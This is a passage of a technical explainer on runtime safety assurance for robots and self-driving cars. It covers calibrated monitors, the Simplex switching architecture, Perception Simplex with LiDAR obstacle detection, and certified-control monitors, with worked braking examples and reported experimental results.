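2. Build a monitor for each assumption and calibrate it on recorded data. Among all the moments when a calibrated monitor outputs 0.8, the assumption holds 80 percent of the time.
3. Combine the outputs according to the logic of the proof.

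If the proof needs two independent assumptions to both hold, the combined confidence is the product of the confidence in each, so 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. If either assumption is enough, as with two redundant sensors, the combined confidence is 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.98. That figure is too high if the sensors tend to fail together.

Ruchkin and colleagues tested multiplying the confidences of two monitors on a simulated car that has to build up speed to climb a hill, and on a simulated underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and sometimes has a stuck fin. They scored each monitor by how often it gave a higher confidence to a randomly chosen safe moment than to a randomly chosen unsafe one, so guessing would score 0.5. For the car, the two monitors scored 0.70 and 0.67, and their product scored 0.78. For the underwater vehicle, the monitors scored 0.80 and 0.66, and their product scored 0.82.

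These monitors are useful but far from reliable. Ruchkin and colleagues tried to make them more cautious, but the car's monitors were still overconfident when they reported more than 90 percent confidence. The researchers therefore suggest using such monitors as an early warning, for example to switch to a backup controller, and not to make the final decision about safety. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* points out that runtime monitors in general can also be wrong because their inputs are wrong.

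Each repeated check adds another chance of a false alarm. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) uses a statistical test designed for continuous checking, which limits the probability of a false alarm over the whole run. An alarm triggers an intervention. However, the test's limit on false alarms does not limit missed alarms, which are more dangerous.

### What uncertainty costs

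Every method that protects the robot from larger errors also restricts what it can do. The table shows the highest speed at which the robot from the wall example may keep driving when it estimates that the wall is 1.2 m away. As before, the robot brakes at 2 m/s² and reconsiders its action every 0.2 s.

| Largest possible distance error | Highest permitted speed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 m/s |
| 0.3 m | 1.5 m/s |
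| 0.6 m | 1.2 m/s |
| 0.9 m | 0.8 m/s |
| 1.2 m | 0 |

In the last row, the robot might already be touching the wall, so it has to stand still.

Slowing down does not always help. A robot 0.6 m wide has 0.2 m to spare on each side of a 1 m doorway. If its sideways position may be off by 0.3 m, it could hit the frame at any speed, so its only safe choice is to stop outside. From there it could look for better information, as the quadcopter and the rover do, but that takes time or energy and may not work. Sun and colleagues point out that the quadcopter's next measurement is not guaranteed to be more accurate than the last.

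A robot that waits too long may have no safe action left. Suppose it is driving at 1.5 m/s and detects a box 0.5 m ahead, but cannot tell whether the box is slightly to the left or slightly to the right. It needs 0.5625 m to stop, so it is too late to brake. Steering left is safe only if the box is on the right, and steering right only if it is on the left. No command is safe in both cases, even though the robot could easily avoid the box if it knew which side the box was on. It needed to brake earlier, while stopping was still safe in both cases.

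## How does Simplex-style runtime assurance work?

Runtime assurance means monitoring a system while it runs and overriding it before it becomes unsafe. The Simplex architecture is a form of runtime assurance that provides a rule for when to take control of a robot away from an unreliable controller. The switch has to happen while the robot can still reach safety.

### A simple core

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, set out the argument for this design in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001). According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally wanted it for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and updating control software while it ran. It has three parts:

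- a capable controller that nobody has verified, such as a neural network;
- a simple backup controller that engineers have proved safe;
- a decision module that chooses which of the two drives the robot.

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the principle with sorting. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but not a fast one. They can still use the fast one if a verified checker confirms that its output is in order and contains the original items. If the output is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the items instead.

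A robot's commands are harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether a steering command is correct. Sha's solution is to check the command's consequences and let the robot carry it out as long as the backup controller could still cope with the resulting state. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a second one based on the older, simpler control laws of the 747. The first should keep the aircraft within the range of states that the second can stabilise.

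Simplex uses a simple backup instead of a vote among several complex controllers. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides on Sha's paper, explains this choice with a reliability model. A program of complexity C that receives development effort E works with probability e^(−C/E), in suitable units. With C = 1 and E = 10, one program is 90 percent reliable. Three programs that share the same effort are each 74 percent reliable, and a majority vote among them is right only 83 percent of the time, even if their faults are independent. A backup one-tenth as complex is 98 percent reliable with half the total effort. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why the backup has to be simple.

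### The recoverable set and the switching rule

The decision module relies on the recoverable set, the states from which the backup can still keep the system safe. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) defines it as the largest set R that contains no unsafe states and is invariant under the backup, meaning that the system never leaves R while the backup is in control.

Let T be the decision period, the time between two checks, and let Reach(x, T) contain every state that the capable controller could bring about from x within that time. The rule is to keep the capable controller only if

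Reach(x, T) ⊆ R

Safety again follows by induction, because the robot stays in R until the next check under either controller. The only property of the capable controller that the proof uses is the range of commands it can give.

For the robot driving towards a wall at 1.5 m/s, let the backup be full braking at 2 m/s², with a delay of 0.2 s before the brakes take effect. The decision module runs every 0.1 s, and the capable controller can accelerate by up to 1 m/s². The worst case is that it accelerates right up to the next check:

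1. During the decision period, the robot covers 0.155 m and reaches 1.6 m/s.
2. During the brake delay, it covers another 0.32 m.
3. Braking from 1.6 m/s takes 0.64 m.

The total is 1.115 m, so the module must switch when the wall is about 1.12 m away. If the controller was not accelerating, the robot stops about 25 cm short. The module can be less cautious if it checks the command that the controller actually proposes. For a command to hold the speed at 1.5 m/s, the limit is 1.01 m.

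The recoverable set is rarely this easy to calculate. Foo describes Sha's method, which finds the largest ellipsoid within the system's limits that the system never leaves while the backup is in control. *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates* instead derives the set from a safety proof of the backup, and tests this on a water pump and a car that obeys stop signs. If the calculated set is too small, the robot remains safe but switches to the backup more often than necessary.

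### Applying the rule to an estimate

The decision module does not know x. Given an estimate y, it can use the inverse perception contract M⁻¹(y), the set of true states that could have produced y, and keep the capable controller only if

Reach(x, T) ⊆ R for every x in M⁻¹(y)

If perception satisfies the contract, the true state is one of those checked, so the proof still holds. In the example of the robot and the wall, the riskiest of these states has the shortest distance and the highest speed.

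| Possible error and decision period | Switch at an estimated distance of |
|---|---|
| Exact estimates, 0.1 s | 1.12 m |
| Distance off by up to 0.3 m, 0.1 s | 1.42 m |
| Speed also up to 0.1 m/s too low, 0.1 s | 1.53 m |
| Both errors, 0.2 s | 1.81 m |

If perception reports no wall at all, the candidates include every distance at which the contract permits a miss. The robot may then keep driving at 1.5 m/s only if the contract guarantees that perception detects any wall within 1.12 m. (A variant called Perception Simplex deals with obstacles that the main perception system misses.)

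The backup may need estimates too. Full braking works without knowing where the wall is, but a backup that steers around obstacles depends on perception after the switch. Its recoverable set has to allow for errors in those later estimates as well as the error in the estimate that triggered the switch.

### Handing control back

In the original architecture, the capable controller stayed disabled after a switch until a person re-enabled it. That is safe, but one bad command can end the mission.

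Control can safely return to the capable controller automatically whenever the switching rule would allow that controller to drive. Used alone, though, this condition can cause rapid switching. Suppose the robot has stopped 25 cm from the wall. A stationary robot needs only about 3 cm to satisfy the rule, so the capable controller regains control at once, speeds up and soon triggers another switch.

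Engineers prevent this by making the hand-back condition stricter than the switching condition. For example, they could require that no switch be possible during the next second. A stationary robot that accelerates at 1 m/s² covers 0.5 m in that time and reaches 1 m/s, a speed at which it needs another 0.63 m. The wall would therefore have to be at least 1.13 m away.

With this condition, a backup that only brakes would leave the robot stuck 25 cm from the wall. In Phan and colleagues' simulated rover, the backup brakes, turns to a safe heading and drives until there is enough room. At its top speed of 0.8 m/s, the rover switches to the backup when an obstacle is about 0.5 m away, but the capable controller regains control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. Another option is a minimum time between switches.

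### A switch that came too late

*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) builds the rule into a programming language for robots. The programmer supplies both controllers and the safety conditions, and the compiler generates the decision module. The backup runs as a separate program on its own schedule, so the module checks two decision periods ahead to ensure that the backup runs at least once before the robot can leave the safe set. For the robot and the wall, this would move the switching point from 1.12 m to 1.38 m.

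Desai and colleagues protected a surveillance drone's flight control, route planner and battery management in this way. The battery module lands the drone when the charge might soon be too low for a safe landing, and allows another mission only when the charge is above 85 percent. The modules' separate guarantees also hold together as long as no two modules control the same output.

With SOTER, the drone finished a test course in 14 s, compared with 24 s using only the backup controller and 10 s using only the unverified controller, which could cause collisions. In 104 hours of simulated flight over about 1,500 km, the backup controllers intervened 109 times to avoid a potential failure, and the unverified controllers were in control more than 96 percent of the time.

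The drone also crashed 34 times, about once every three hours. In every crash, the decision module had switched, but the computer did not run the backup soon enough. The theorem assumes that each program runs on time, and the ordinary operating system used in the tests did not ensure this. Desai and colleagues expected a real-time operating system to prevent such crashes but had not tested one. They had also made the task easier by assuming no wind, fixed obstacles at known positions, and a state estimate that is accurate within bounds. In *SOTER on ROS* (2020), Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues later brought the framework to the Robot Operating System, a widely used set of robot software, and tested it on several simulated robots.

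### Learning from the backup, and doing without a verified one

Phan and colleagues let the capable controller, a neural network, keep learning while the backup drives. The network still proposes commands, a simulator calculates where they would have led, and training penalises commands that would have taken the rover out of the recoverable set. The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, and the network received about 71,000 updates during those takeovers. On 1,000 test runs, the updates cut the number that would have needed the backup from 100 to 8, and the number that reached the target rose from 865 to 970.

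How the network learns from an intervention strongly affects whether it keeps giving unrecoverable commands. For a simulated pendulum, Phan and colleagues replaced each unrecoverable command with the backup's command and trained some networks on the replacement. These networks gave an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, while networks penalised for their own unrecoverable commands gave none. A network that is never penalised for its mistakes apparently keeps making them, so a robot trained behind a safety layer may depend on that layer completely.

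The backup itself can be hard to verify, especially for aircraft or groups of robots. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, therefore check its plans while the system runs:

1. The capable controller proposes one command.
2. The backup extends it into a complete plan that ends in lasting safety, such as a stop.
3. The decision module tests the whole plan on a model of the system.
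4. If the plan passes, the module stores it and carries out the first command. Otherwise, it continues with the last plan that passed.

The system always has a tested plan, so it stays safe even if both controllers fail or the test takes too long. This requires a safe plan at the start and an accurate model of motion.

In simulation, 12 robots crossed a circle to the opposite side. The module rejected 10 proposals, and the robots stayed at least 1.724 units apart, above the limit of 1.7. In another test, 15 simulated F-16s stayed at least 1,500.5 feet apart, just above the 1,500-foot limit, even though their backup neural networks were unsafe when used directly. On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. If the computer simulated 15 aircraft one after another, it could look only about 7 s ahead in the 2 s between decisions, and 7 s may be too short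 to complete a plan.

To account for uncertain perception, Mehmood and colleagues also let the position and velocity of each of seven robots be off by up to 0.1 units and calculated every state that the plan could lead to, which took about 1.5 milliseconds. The set of possible states grew over time because a stored plan does not correct for errors as it runs. But the robots can carry it out without new estimates, which is useful if perception fails after the test.

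### The aviation standard

Aviation already has a standard for such systems, ASTM F3269, which the standards organisation ASTM first approved in 2017. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, July 2021), covers functions that manufacturers cannot certify by traditional methods, including software whose source code is unavailable. ASTM wrote the standard for drones, but it may also apply to parts of crewed aircraft.

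The standard divides the protective system into an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and a recovery function. Manufacturers use it to derive requirements they can verify. It also lets them update the unassured function after certification with fewer changes to the approval, which suits neural networks that need retraining. One of its worked examples is a machine-learning autopilot, and another covers timing.

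Ground collision avoidance is another example. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that the backup in the Auto GCAS system is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so its recoverable set depends on whether this manoeuvre would clear the terrain.

### Learned robot policies

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) tests Simplex on a real wheeled robot. The capable controller was a network that had learned to follow a path by imitating examples. The backup was a conventional path follower with several settings. Before the robot ran, the researchers calculated which position and heading errors each setting could correct under different conditions. The decision module then combined these results to suit the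 robot's current situation. The module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the control period. The robot stayed safe, even when the researchers introduced faults.

Robot arms increasingly use diffusion policies, which turn random noise into a short sequence of movements, or vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Neither comes with a safety guarantee. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) adds a layer called PACS that works much like black-box Simplex. PACS checks up to 1,000 times a second that the arm can follow the next part of its path and then stop along that path without harming anyone. If the check fails, the arm carries out the last stop that passed.

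Stopping on the planned path also helps the policy finish its task. A layer that pushes the arm aside to avoid a person can move it to positions that never appeared in training, where the policy may behave unpredictably. The simulated tests had three tasks, with 100 runs of each.

| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| Ordinary controller, no safety layer | 91% |
| Layer that alters the path (control barrier function) | 4% |
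| PACS, no contact allowed | 69% |
| PACS, low-force contact allowed | 72% |

An unprotected version labelled "off" succeeded 70 percent of the time. If this is PACS with its safety checks disabled, most of the drop from 91 percent comes from the way PACS plans the arm's path. Römer and colleagues also used PACS on a real arm to sort blocks beside a person, take blocks from a moving hand and feed someone with a fork. They wrote the algorithm for vision-language-action models as well, but ran the simulated tests with diffusion policies. The guarantee assumes a bounded error in the measured positions of people and objects, and a perception contract would have to supply this kind of bound.

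Other safety layers for vision-language-action models do not follow the Simplex rule. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) corrects the model's commands with a control barrier function instead of switching to a backup. *SafeLoop* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to predict how likely a collision or a dropped object is and how soon it might happen. When the predicted risk is high, the arm returns to a recent waypoint and asks the model for a new action. This may rescue many tasks, but a learned risk score does not prove that the arm can still get back safely.

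Driving companies use a related design. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes independent safety checks for its Alpamayo driving model. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Aligns Open Reasoning Models and DRIVE Hyperion* reports that NVIDIA's learned driving software runs alongside a conventional safety system, and that Alpamayo serves mainly to train smaller models for the cars. Both are product descriptions, so they are weak evidence of how well the safety system works.

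### What the proof takes for granted

Simplex protects a robot from any mistake by the capable controller, but *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that this guarantee holds only if the backup controller and the decision module run correctly. A fault that crashes a shared computer could stop all three at once, so Mehmood and colleagues suggest running unverified controllers on separate hardware.

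The robot also has to move as the model predicts. In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn that physical failures can change a system's dynamics and invalidate the original design. If worn brakes slow the robot at only 1 m/s² instead of 2, it needs 1.43 m to stop from 1.5 m/s. If it switched to the backup 1.12 m from the wall, it would hit the wall at about 0.8 m/s, even if perception were perfect and the backup started on time.

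Finally, the backup must be safe in the situation where it takes over. Phan and colleagues tested Simplex on a simulated artificial pancreas whose backup turns off the insulin pump. Turning off the pump cannot undo an overdose, so the module has to switch to the backup before the patient has received too much insulin. A robot arm that freezes may keep someone's hand trapped, and a delivery robot that stops on a railway crossing is in more danger than one that keeps moving.

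*Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) includes a check for this problem. Its method trains a model to hold the arm still when it should not continue. Before training, the researchers test a scripted hold in the states where the robot might have to stop, and they use the method only for tasks that pass. This test covers only the scenes the researchers tried, so in a new scene the robot has to rely on perception to recognise that stopping would be dangerous.

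## What if the safety monitor's own perception is wrong?

A Simplex decision module that uses the same estimate as the main controller makes the same mistakes about the scene. If perception reports a wall 0.9 m away as 3 m away, the module leaves the neural network in charge and the backup never brakes. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) points out that standard Simplex designs interpret the sensor data outside the safety controller, so the safety argument also has to show that this interpretation is correct.

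A second neural network could catch some of these errors, but engineers would have just as much trouble proving that it works. They can instead give the safety layer an easier perceptual task. The main system has to recognise lanes, signs, vehicles and people, while the safety layer may only need to detect whether something solid is in the way. A short geometric algorithm can do that using distance measurements.

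### Four crashes and a simpler task

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to cars. Its mission layer is a complete driving system that uses neural networks for perception. Its safety layer detects obstacles with LiDAR, which measures distances with laser beams, and brakes if the mission layer has missed one.

Bansal and colleagues chose to focus on missed obstacles because of four fatal crashes with public investigation reports. In Florida in 2016, a car under automated control missed a truck in its path. In California in 2018, another missed a crash attenuator, a roadside device that absorbs impacts. In 2019, a third missed a white semi-trailer. In Arizona in 2018, the perception system kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and ended up ignoring the person. Bansal and colleagues caution that these faults did not necessarily cause the crashes,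 and four cases are too few to show how common such faults are. *Certified Perception for Autonomous Cars*, by Guajardo, Bryan and colleagues, cites a study of nearly 160,000 cases in which automated driving was disengaged. The study attributed 21 percent directly to perception, mostly to errors in detecting objects.

The Arizona crash shows the danger of making detection depend on classification. Bansal and colleagues argue that avoiding an obstacle does not require classifying it. Let O₁ to O_M be the regions that the obstacles occupy. A car at position x avoids them all if

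x ∉ O₁ and … and x ∉ O_M, which is the same as x ∉ O₁ ∪ … ∪ O_M

The controller therefore needs only the combined region, not the identity of each obstacle or the boundaries between obstacles.

This is clearly right for stationary obstacles. For moving ones, the controller also has to predict which region they will occupy next, and identifying an object as a child or a lamp post helps. Perception Simplex avoids classification by calculating everywhere an obstacle could go, given its current speed and maximum acceleration. It treats an obstacle as a risk if the obstacle could reach the car's path before the car can stop. This caution can cause unnecessary braking.

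The safety layer can ignore other details too. An obstacle's height matters only if the car might fit underneath, and an obstacle completely hidden behind another needs no separate detection. Underestimating a distance may slow the car but does not cause a collision, so only overestimates need a strict limit. The safety layer then needs only the distance to the obstacle and a line on the road that the car must not cross.

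### The smallest obstacle that LiDAR must detect

The safety layer uses an existing algorithm called Depth Clustering to detect obstacles. A LiDAR sensor on the roof sends out a vertical fan of beams in each direction. Starting with the lowest beam, the algorithm calculates the slope of the line between each pair of neighbouring points where beams hit something. A flat road has a slope of 0 degrees and an upright surface has a slope of 90. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees from one pair to the next, the algorithm marks an obstacle.

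Suppose the sensor is 2 m above a flat road and a box stands 20 m away. One beam hits the road about 0.5 m in front of the box, the next hits the box 5 cm above the road, and a third hits it at 15 cm. The slope is about 6 degrees between the first two points and 90 degrees between the next two. The algorithm detects the box from this 84-degree change. If the box were 10 cm tall, the third beam would pass over it and hit the road behind. All the slopes would stay within a few degrees of each other, and the algorithm would treat the box as part of the road.

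*Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022), an earlier paper by the same group, turned this reasoning into a detectability model, which gives how tall an obstacle must be at each distance for the algorithm to detect it. The main step of the proof considers two neighbouring beams that hit an upright obstacle. If α is the slope from the last point on the road to the first point on the obstacle, the slope changes by α and then by 90 − α. These changes add up to 90 degrees, so at least one is 45 degrees or more, well above the threshold of 10. If only one beam hits the obstacle, the algorithm detects it if α itself exceeds the threshold.

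The minimum height rises with distance because the beams spread out. The model approximates it from above with the line kx + b, where x is the distance and k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. Further results cover leaning surfaces, obstacles raised off the ground, changes in the slope of the road and small measurement errors. For the 64-laser sensor used in the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of driving data, the minimum height stayed below 0.5 m throughout the sensor's 75 m range.

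The model has three constraints:

- Every beam that hits something solid within range has to return a reading.
- The obstacle has to be wide enough for a beam to hit it. For the Waymo sensor, this means about 18 cm at 75 m.
- At least one beam has to hit the road in front of the obstacle. The main Waymo sensor cannot meet this condition for obstacles closer than 6.7 m, so the car needs extra sensors lower down.

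### From detection distance to speed limit

Whenever either layer updates its list of obstacles, the safety layer checks whether the mission layer's detections cover each obstacle it has found. If they don't cover one that the car might hit, the safety layer brakes. It releases the brakes once the mission layer detects the obstacle, even if the car then drives into it. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer that jumps in front of the car. Hitting the deer may be safer than swerving into traffic, and the safety layer cannot determine which is better. Perception Simplex therefore protects against missed obstacles but not against bad decisions about obstacles the mission layer has detected.

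Braking helps only if the safety layer detects the obstacle early enough. Let D be the distance at which detection is guaranteed, minus a small margin. Let a be the car's deceleration and L the longest delay before it brakes. As in the wall example, a car at speed v needs a distance of vL + v²/2a to stop. Setting this equal to D and solving for v gives the highest safe speed:

v_max = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

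In their main theorem, Bansal and colleagues prove that a car below this speed never hits a stationary obstacle that the mission layer has missed, provided the obstacle meets a chosen minimum height and the model's constraints hold. Their simulated car had a 32-laser sensor with a range of 100 m, braked at 7.5 m/s² and had to detect obstacles at least 0.75 m tall. Its speed limit was 17.71 m/s (about 64 km/h).

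That limit corresponds, by the formula, to guaranteed detection at only about 21 m. The same car could drive at about 33 m/s with the better 64-laser sensor, if that sensor detects such obstacles throughout its 75 m range.

The calculation assumes a delay of 10 ms, but the longest processing times that Bansal and colleagues measured for the safety layer's two parts add up to 48 ms. With that delay, a car at 17.71 m/s could hit the obstacle at about 3 m/s. These times also exclude the wait for new sensor data. If the LiDAR scans ten times a second, that wait can add 0.1 s, which lowers the speed limit to about 16.7 m/s. The correction is small, but a guarantee must be based on the longest possible delay.

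### Tests on recorded and simulated drives

Bansal and colleagues tested the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes from the Waymo dataset. The scenes contained 98,224 labelled obstacles, of which 7,565 were at least 6.7 m away and posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison confirmed that the algorithm had detected 7,402 of these. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that it had detected them too. In 153 cases the human-drawn label was misplaced or larger than the obstacle, and in the other 10 the algorithm had split one vehicle into several parts.

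This is good evidence that the constraints hold on clear days, but the 7,565 detections come from only 16 scenes, so they are far from independent. If we count scenes instead, we can conclude from 16 scenes without a miss only that, with 95 percent confidence, fewer than 17 percent of such scenes contain a miss.

They also ran 2,400 simulations with Apollo, Baidu's driving software, as the mission layer. The car started at 5 to 40 m/s with a stationary vehicle 10 to 100 m ahead. In a third of the runs, the researchers deleted that vehicle from the detections Apollo sent to the safety layer. In another third, the car braked from the start, which is the best any safety layer could do. The two sets had the same outcomes below 17.71 m/s, but above that speed the car crashed more often when the vehicle had been deleted from the detections.

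Only three of the eight starting speeds were below the limit, so this result comes from 300 runs with deleted detections. The deletion affected only the detections Apollo sent to the safety layer, so Apollo's own planner may still have reacted to the vehicle in some runs.

### Fog, lasers and false alarms

Fog violates the first constraint because it scatters the LiDAR's beams. Bansal and colleagues give a rule of thumb that a LiDAR's range is inversely proportional to how strongly the air weakens its beam. By this rule, the range falls about tenfold in haze and a hundredfold in dense fog. The table applies the rule to the simulated car.

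| Conditions | LiDAR range | Guaranteed detection distance | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 100 m | 21 m | 17.7 m/s |
| Haze | 10 m | 10 m | 12.1 m/s |
| Dense fog | 1 m | None | No safe speed |

In dense fog that cuts the LiDAR's range to 1 m, the speed formula alone would allow 3.6 m/s. But the sensor is 2.3 m above the road, so none of its beams reach the road, and the third constraint fails. The car also has to know how far its LiDAR can currently reach, and Bansal and colleagues leave the exact calculation of this range to other work. The guarantee therefore still depends on a perceptual judgement, though it is about visibility rather than obstacles.

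The guarantee does not cover deliberate attacks that send false laser signals to the LiDAR, or objects with extremely reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* argues that using a geometric algorithm alongside a neural network makes attacks harder, because the two fail in different ways. An object designed to confuse the network would usually still be solid and tall enough for the LiDAR to detect. The argument seems right for a strange pattern on a truck, but it does not help against false laser signals.

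The proof also does not cover false alarms. The detectability model covers only the step that separates obstacles from the road, but the complete algorithm also filters out noise and groups points into objects, which reduces false alarms. The safety layer uses these extra steps, so until someone analyses them, the proof does not rule out a filter removing a real obstacle.

### Borrowing from the main system

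Bansal, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing*, adapted the design to an air taxi, which stops and hovers when it detects an obstacle below. A fixed speed limit must be set for the worst wind, a full load and two failed engines, which leave a deceleration of only 1.34 m/s². The new version continually estimates the available deceleration and adjusts the limit to match. In a simulated landing from 100 m with no obstacles, this cut the landing time by 34.2 percent. However, a sudden gust can reduce the available deceleration while the taxi is still descending at the old limit, so the guarantee can lapse until the taxi slows down.

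A different problem is that a car's safety layer cannot tell which lane an obstacle is in. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) let it use the lane boundaries that the main system's neural network detects. The safety layer brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for those in the next lane and ignores the rest.

Safety standards normally prohibit a safety layer from using such unverified outputs. Bansal and colleagues prove that one kind is acceptable. If lane detection and obstacle detection do not depend on each other's outputs, a fault in obstacle detection alone cannot make the car unsafe. The safety layer still must not use outputs that feed into obstacle detection, because a single fault in them could disable both layers.

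They tested the design in CARLA, with ten runs per setting and a main system that missed a stationary obstacle.

| System | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle near the car's lane |
|---|---|---|
| Neural driving system alone | Collided in 10 of 10 | Finished 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | Stopped safely in 10 of 10 | Finished 1 of 10 |
| With lane boundaries | Stopped safely in 10 of 10 | Finished 7 of 10 |

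The new safety layer also adds a risk. If lane detection and obstacle detection fail at the same time, it may ignore an obstacle that the old one would have braked for. Bansal and colleagues consider the added risk marginal and note that neither system's guarantee covers double faults. But the size of the risk depends on how often a lane error misleads the safety layer. Suppose both detectors fail, the missed obstacle would cause an accident 90 percent of the time without a safety layer, and the lane error would cause one 10 percent of the time by itself. By their formula, the chance of an accident is 10 percent with the old safety layer and about 50 percent with the new one if the lane error misleads it half the time. Both detectors use the same sensor data, so glare or fog could plausibly impair them together.

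In a separate test, the safety layer reported the missed obstacle in the car's lane to the main system's planner instead of braking at once. The planner steered around it and finished in 29 of 39 runs. Like the original, this version assumes that obstacles are stationary or moving away, which suits motorways better than city streets.

### Making the main system prove its case

Jackson and colleagues had considered and rejected giving a safety monitor its own simplified perception. They want a monitor to be verifiable, to intervene only when necessary, and to prevent accidents in a wide range of typical conditions, and they argue that one with simplified perception cannot do all three. In snow, for example, it has to tell snowflakes from real obstacles. A crude filter either stops the car for snow or misses a motorcycle, and a sophisticated one is hard to verify. Perception Simplex finished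 only 1 run in 10 past a harmless obstacle, which supports their argument.

Their alternative, certified control, makes the main system submit evidence that its next action is safe. The monitor only checks this evidence, called a certificate, which is much easier than producing it. To drive on, the main system selects LiDAR points that show a clear path. The sensor signs each point cryptographically so that the main system cannot invent any. The monitor then checks that

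- every point is at least the car's stopping distance away;
- the points extend across the whole width and height of the lane ahead;
- the gaps between neighbouring points are no larger than a set limit.

Each point shows that a beam reached it without hitting anything on the way. If neighbouring points are at most 10 cm apart, an obstacle more than 10 cm wide and tall would have blocked at least one beam, and that beam would have returned a shorter distance.

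The main system can use any method to filter out snow, including a neural network. Removing only scattered snowflakes leaves enough points, but if the filter wrongly removes the points on a real obstacle, it leaves a hole and the monitor rejects the certificate. Jackson and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale car, with confetti as snow and plastic cables as fallen branches. The monitor accepted certificates that left out the confetti and rejected those that left out the cables. The monitor had 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the main system's part, and the researchers proved by hand that the monitor's code matches its specification.

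A second certificate covers lane markings. The monitor checks that the two proposed lines are parallel, the right distance apart and visible in the camera image. On recorded drives with openpilot, a driver-assistance system, it caught several lane-detection errors. But it also rejected a correct line because the paint had faded, and it could not confirm lines hidden behind other cars. A third certificate adds LiDAR points so the monitor can check that the lines are on the ground. With it, the monitor rejected a raised strip of tape that looked like a lane line in the camera image. However, the monitor had to accept the main system's calculation of where the ground was without checking it.

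Guajardo and colleagues extended certificates to whole scenes. The main system sorts LiDAR points into objects. The monitor then checks that each object's points are close together and move at similar speeds, that the points leave no gaps in the view, that points labelled as ground are at ground level, and that nothing is within stopping distance. They tested this in four CARLA scenarios: following a car, approaching a stationary one, meeting a crossing bicycle, and approaching two vehicles that the main system might mistake for one. In the bicycle scenario, based on the Arizona crash, the monitor found the bicycle too close for the car's speed and would have ordered emergency braking.

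The monitor cannot detect when the main system has split one object into several. It may also reject a correct certificate when a surface is at such a steep angle to the beams that neighbouring points on it are far apart. It does not account for sensor noise. Open sky returns no beams, so Guajardo and colleagues represent it as points at infinite distance. This is safe only if the sensor can distinguish sky from a dark object that absorbed the beam.

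These certificates cannot handle some cases. A tall, thin pole can fit between the points, and a paper bag looks the same as a rock of the same size. A driving system that turns images directly into steering commands may not produce the evidence a certificate needs. When a certificate fails, the car has to stop or take another safe action, even if the road is clear and the fault is only in the main system's software.

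### What geometry can and cannot settle

For obstacle detection, simplifying the task makes much of the perception assumption provable. The perception contract requires the safety layer to report every obstacle above a certain size within a certain distance. Engineers can use the detectability model to prove that the core algorithm does this as long as the beams return and the other constraints hold. They still have to test these conditions, but they can test each one separately and don't have to repeat the tests when they retrain the main system's neural network.

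A monitor can use geometry to partly check the detection of signs with standard shapes. In *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification*, Roßbach and Leuschel (2023) used a neural network to find three German railway signs, one that means stop and two that permit the train to continue. Each sign has two similar shapes arranged at an angle that identifies the sign. The monitor accepts a detection only if it finds two such shapes at the expected angle. On 28,283 generated images, it cut one network's false detections from 3,545 to 3, but it also rejected 3,959 of the network's 26,790 correct detections.

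This trade-off is safe for a sign that permits movement, because a rejection only delays the train. For a stop sign, rejecting a correct detection could let the train continue, so the train would have to stop even when the monitor rejects the detection. The monitor also cannot recover signs that the network never detects. Even before the monitor rejected any detections, the network with the fewest misses found only 61 percent of the signs.

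Geometric measurements do not capture meaning or intention. For example, LiDAR distances do not show whether a traffic light is red or whether a pedestrian is about to step into the road. Robot arms have similar problems. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) notes that simple state measurements are often unavailable for tasks such as ensuring that a gripper does not drop an object before reaching a deposit box. It defines its rules over a neural network's internal representations instead. This lets engineers monitor many more tasks, but it makes the monitor depend on learned perception again.

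## What must a checker of language-model plans assume about the scene?

To apply the rule "never carry a hot pan near a person", a robot must determine where the solid objects are, and also whether the object in its gripper is a pan, whether the pan is hot, and whether the shape beside the stove is a person.

Such rules matter most for robots that take orders in ordinary language. A language model turns the order into a plan, a short list of actions such as "go to the kitchen" and "pick up the pan". Perception supplies a scene graph, a map of labelled objects and regions. Its edges show which regions connect and which objects the robot can reach from each region. The checker uses the graph to test the plan against the rules and blocks it if it breaks one.

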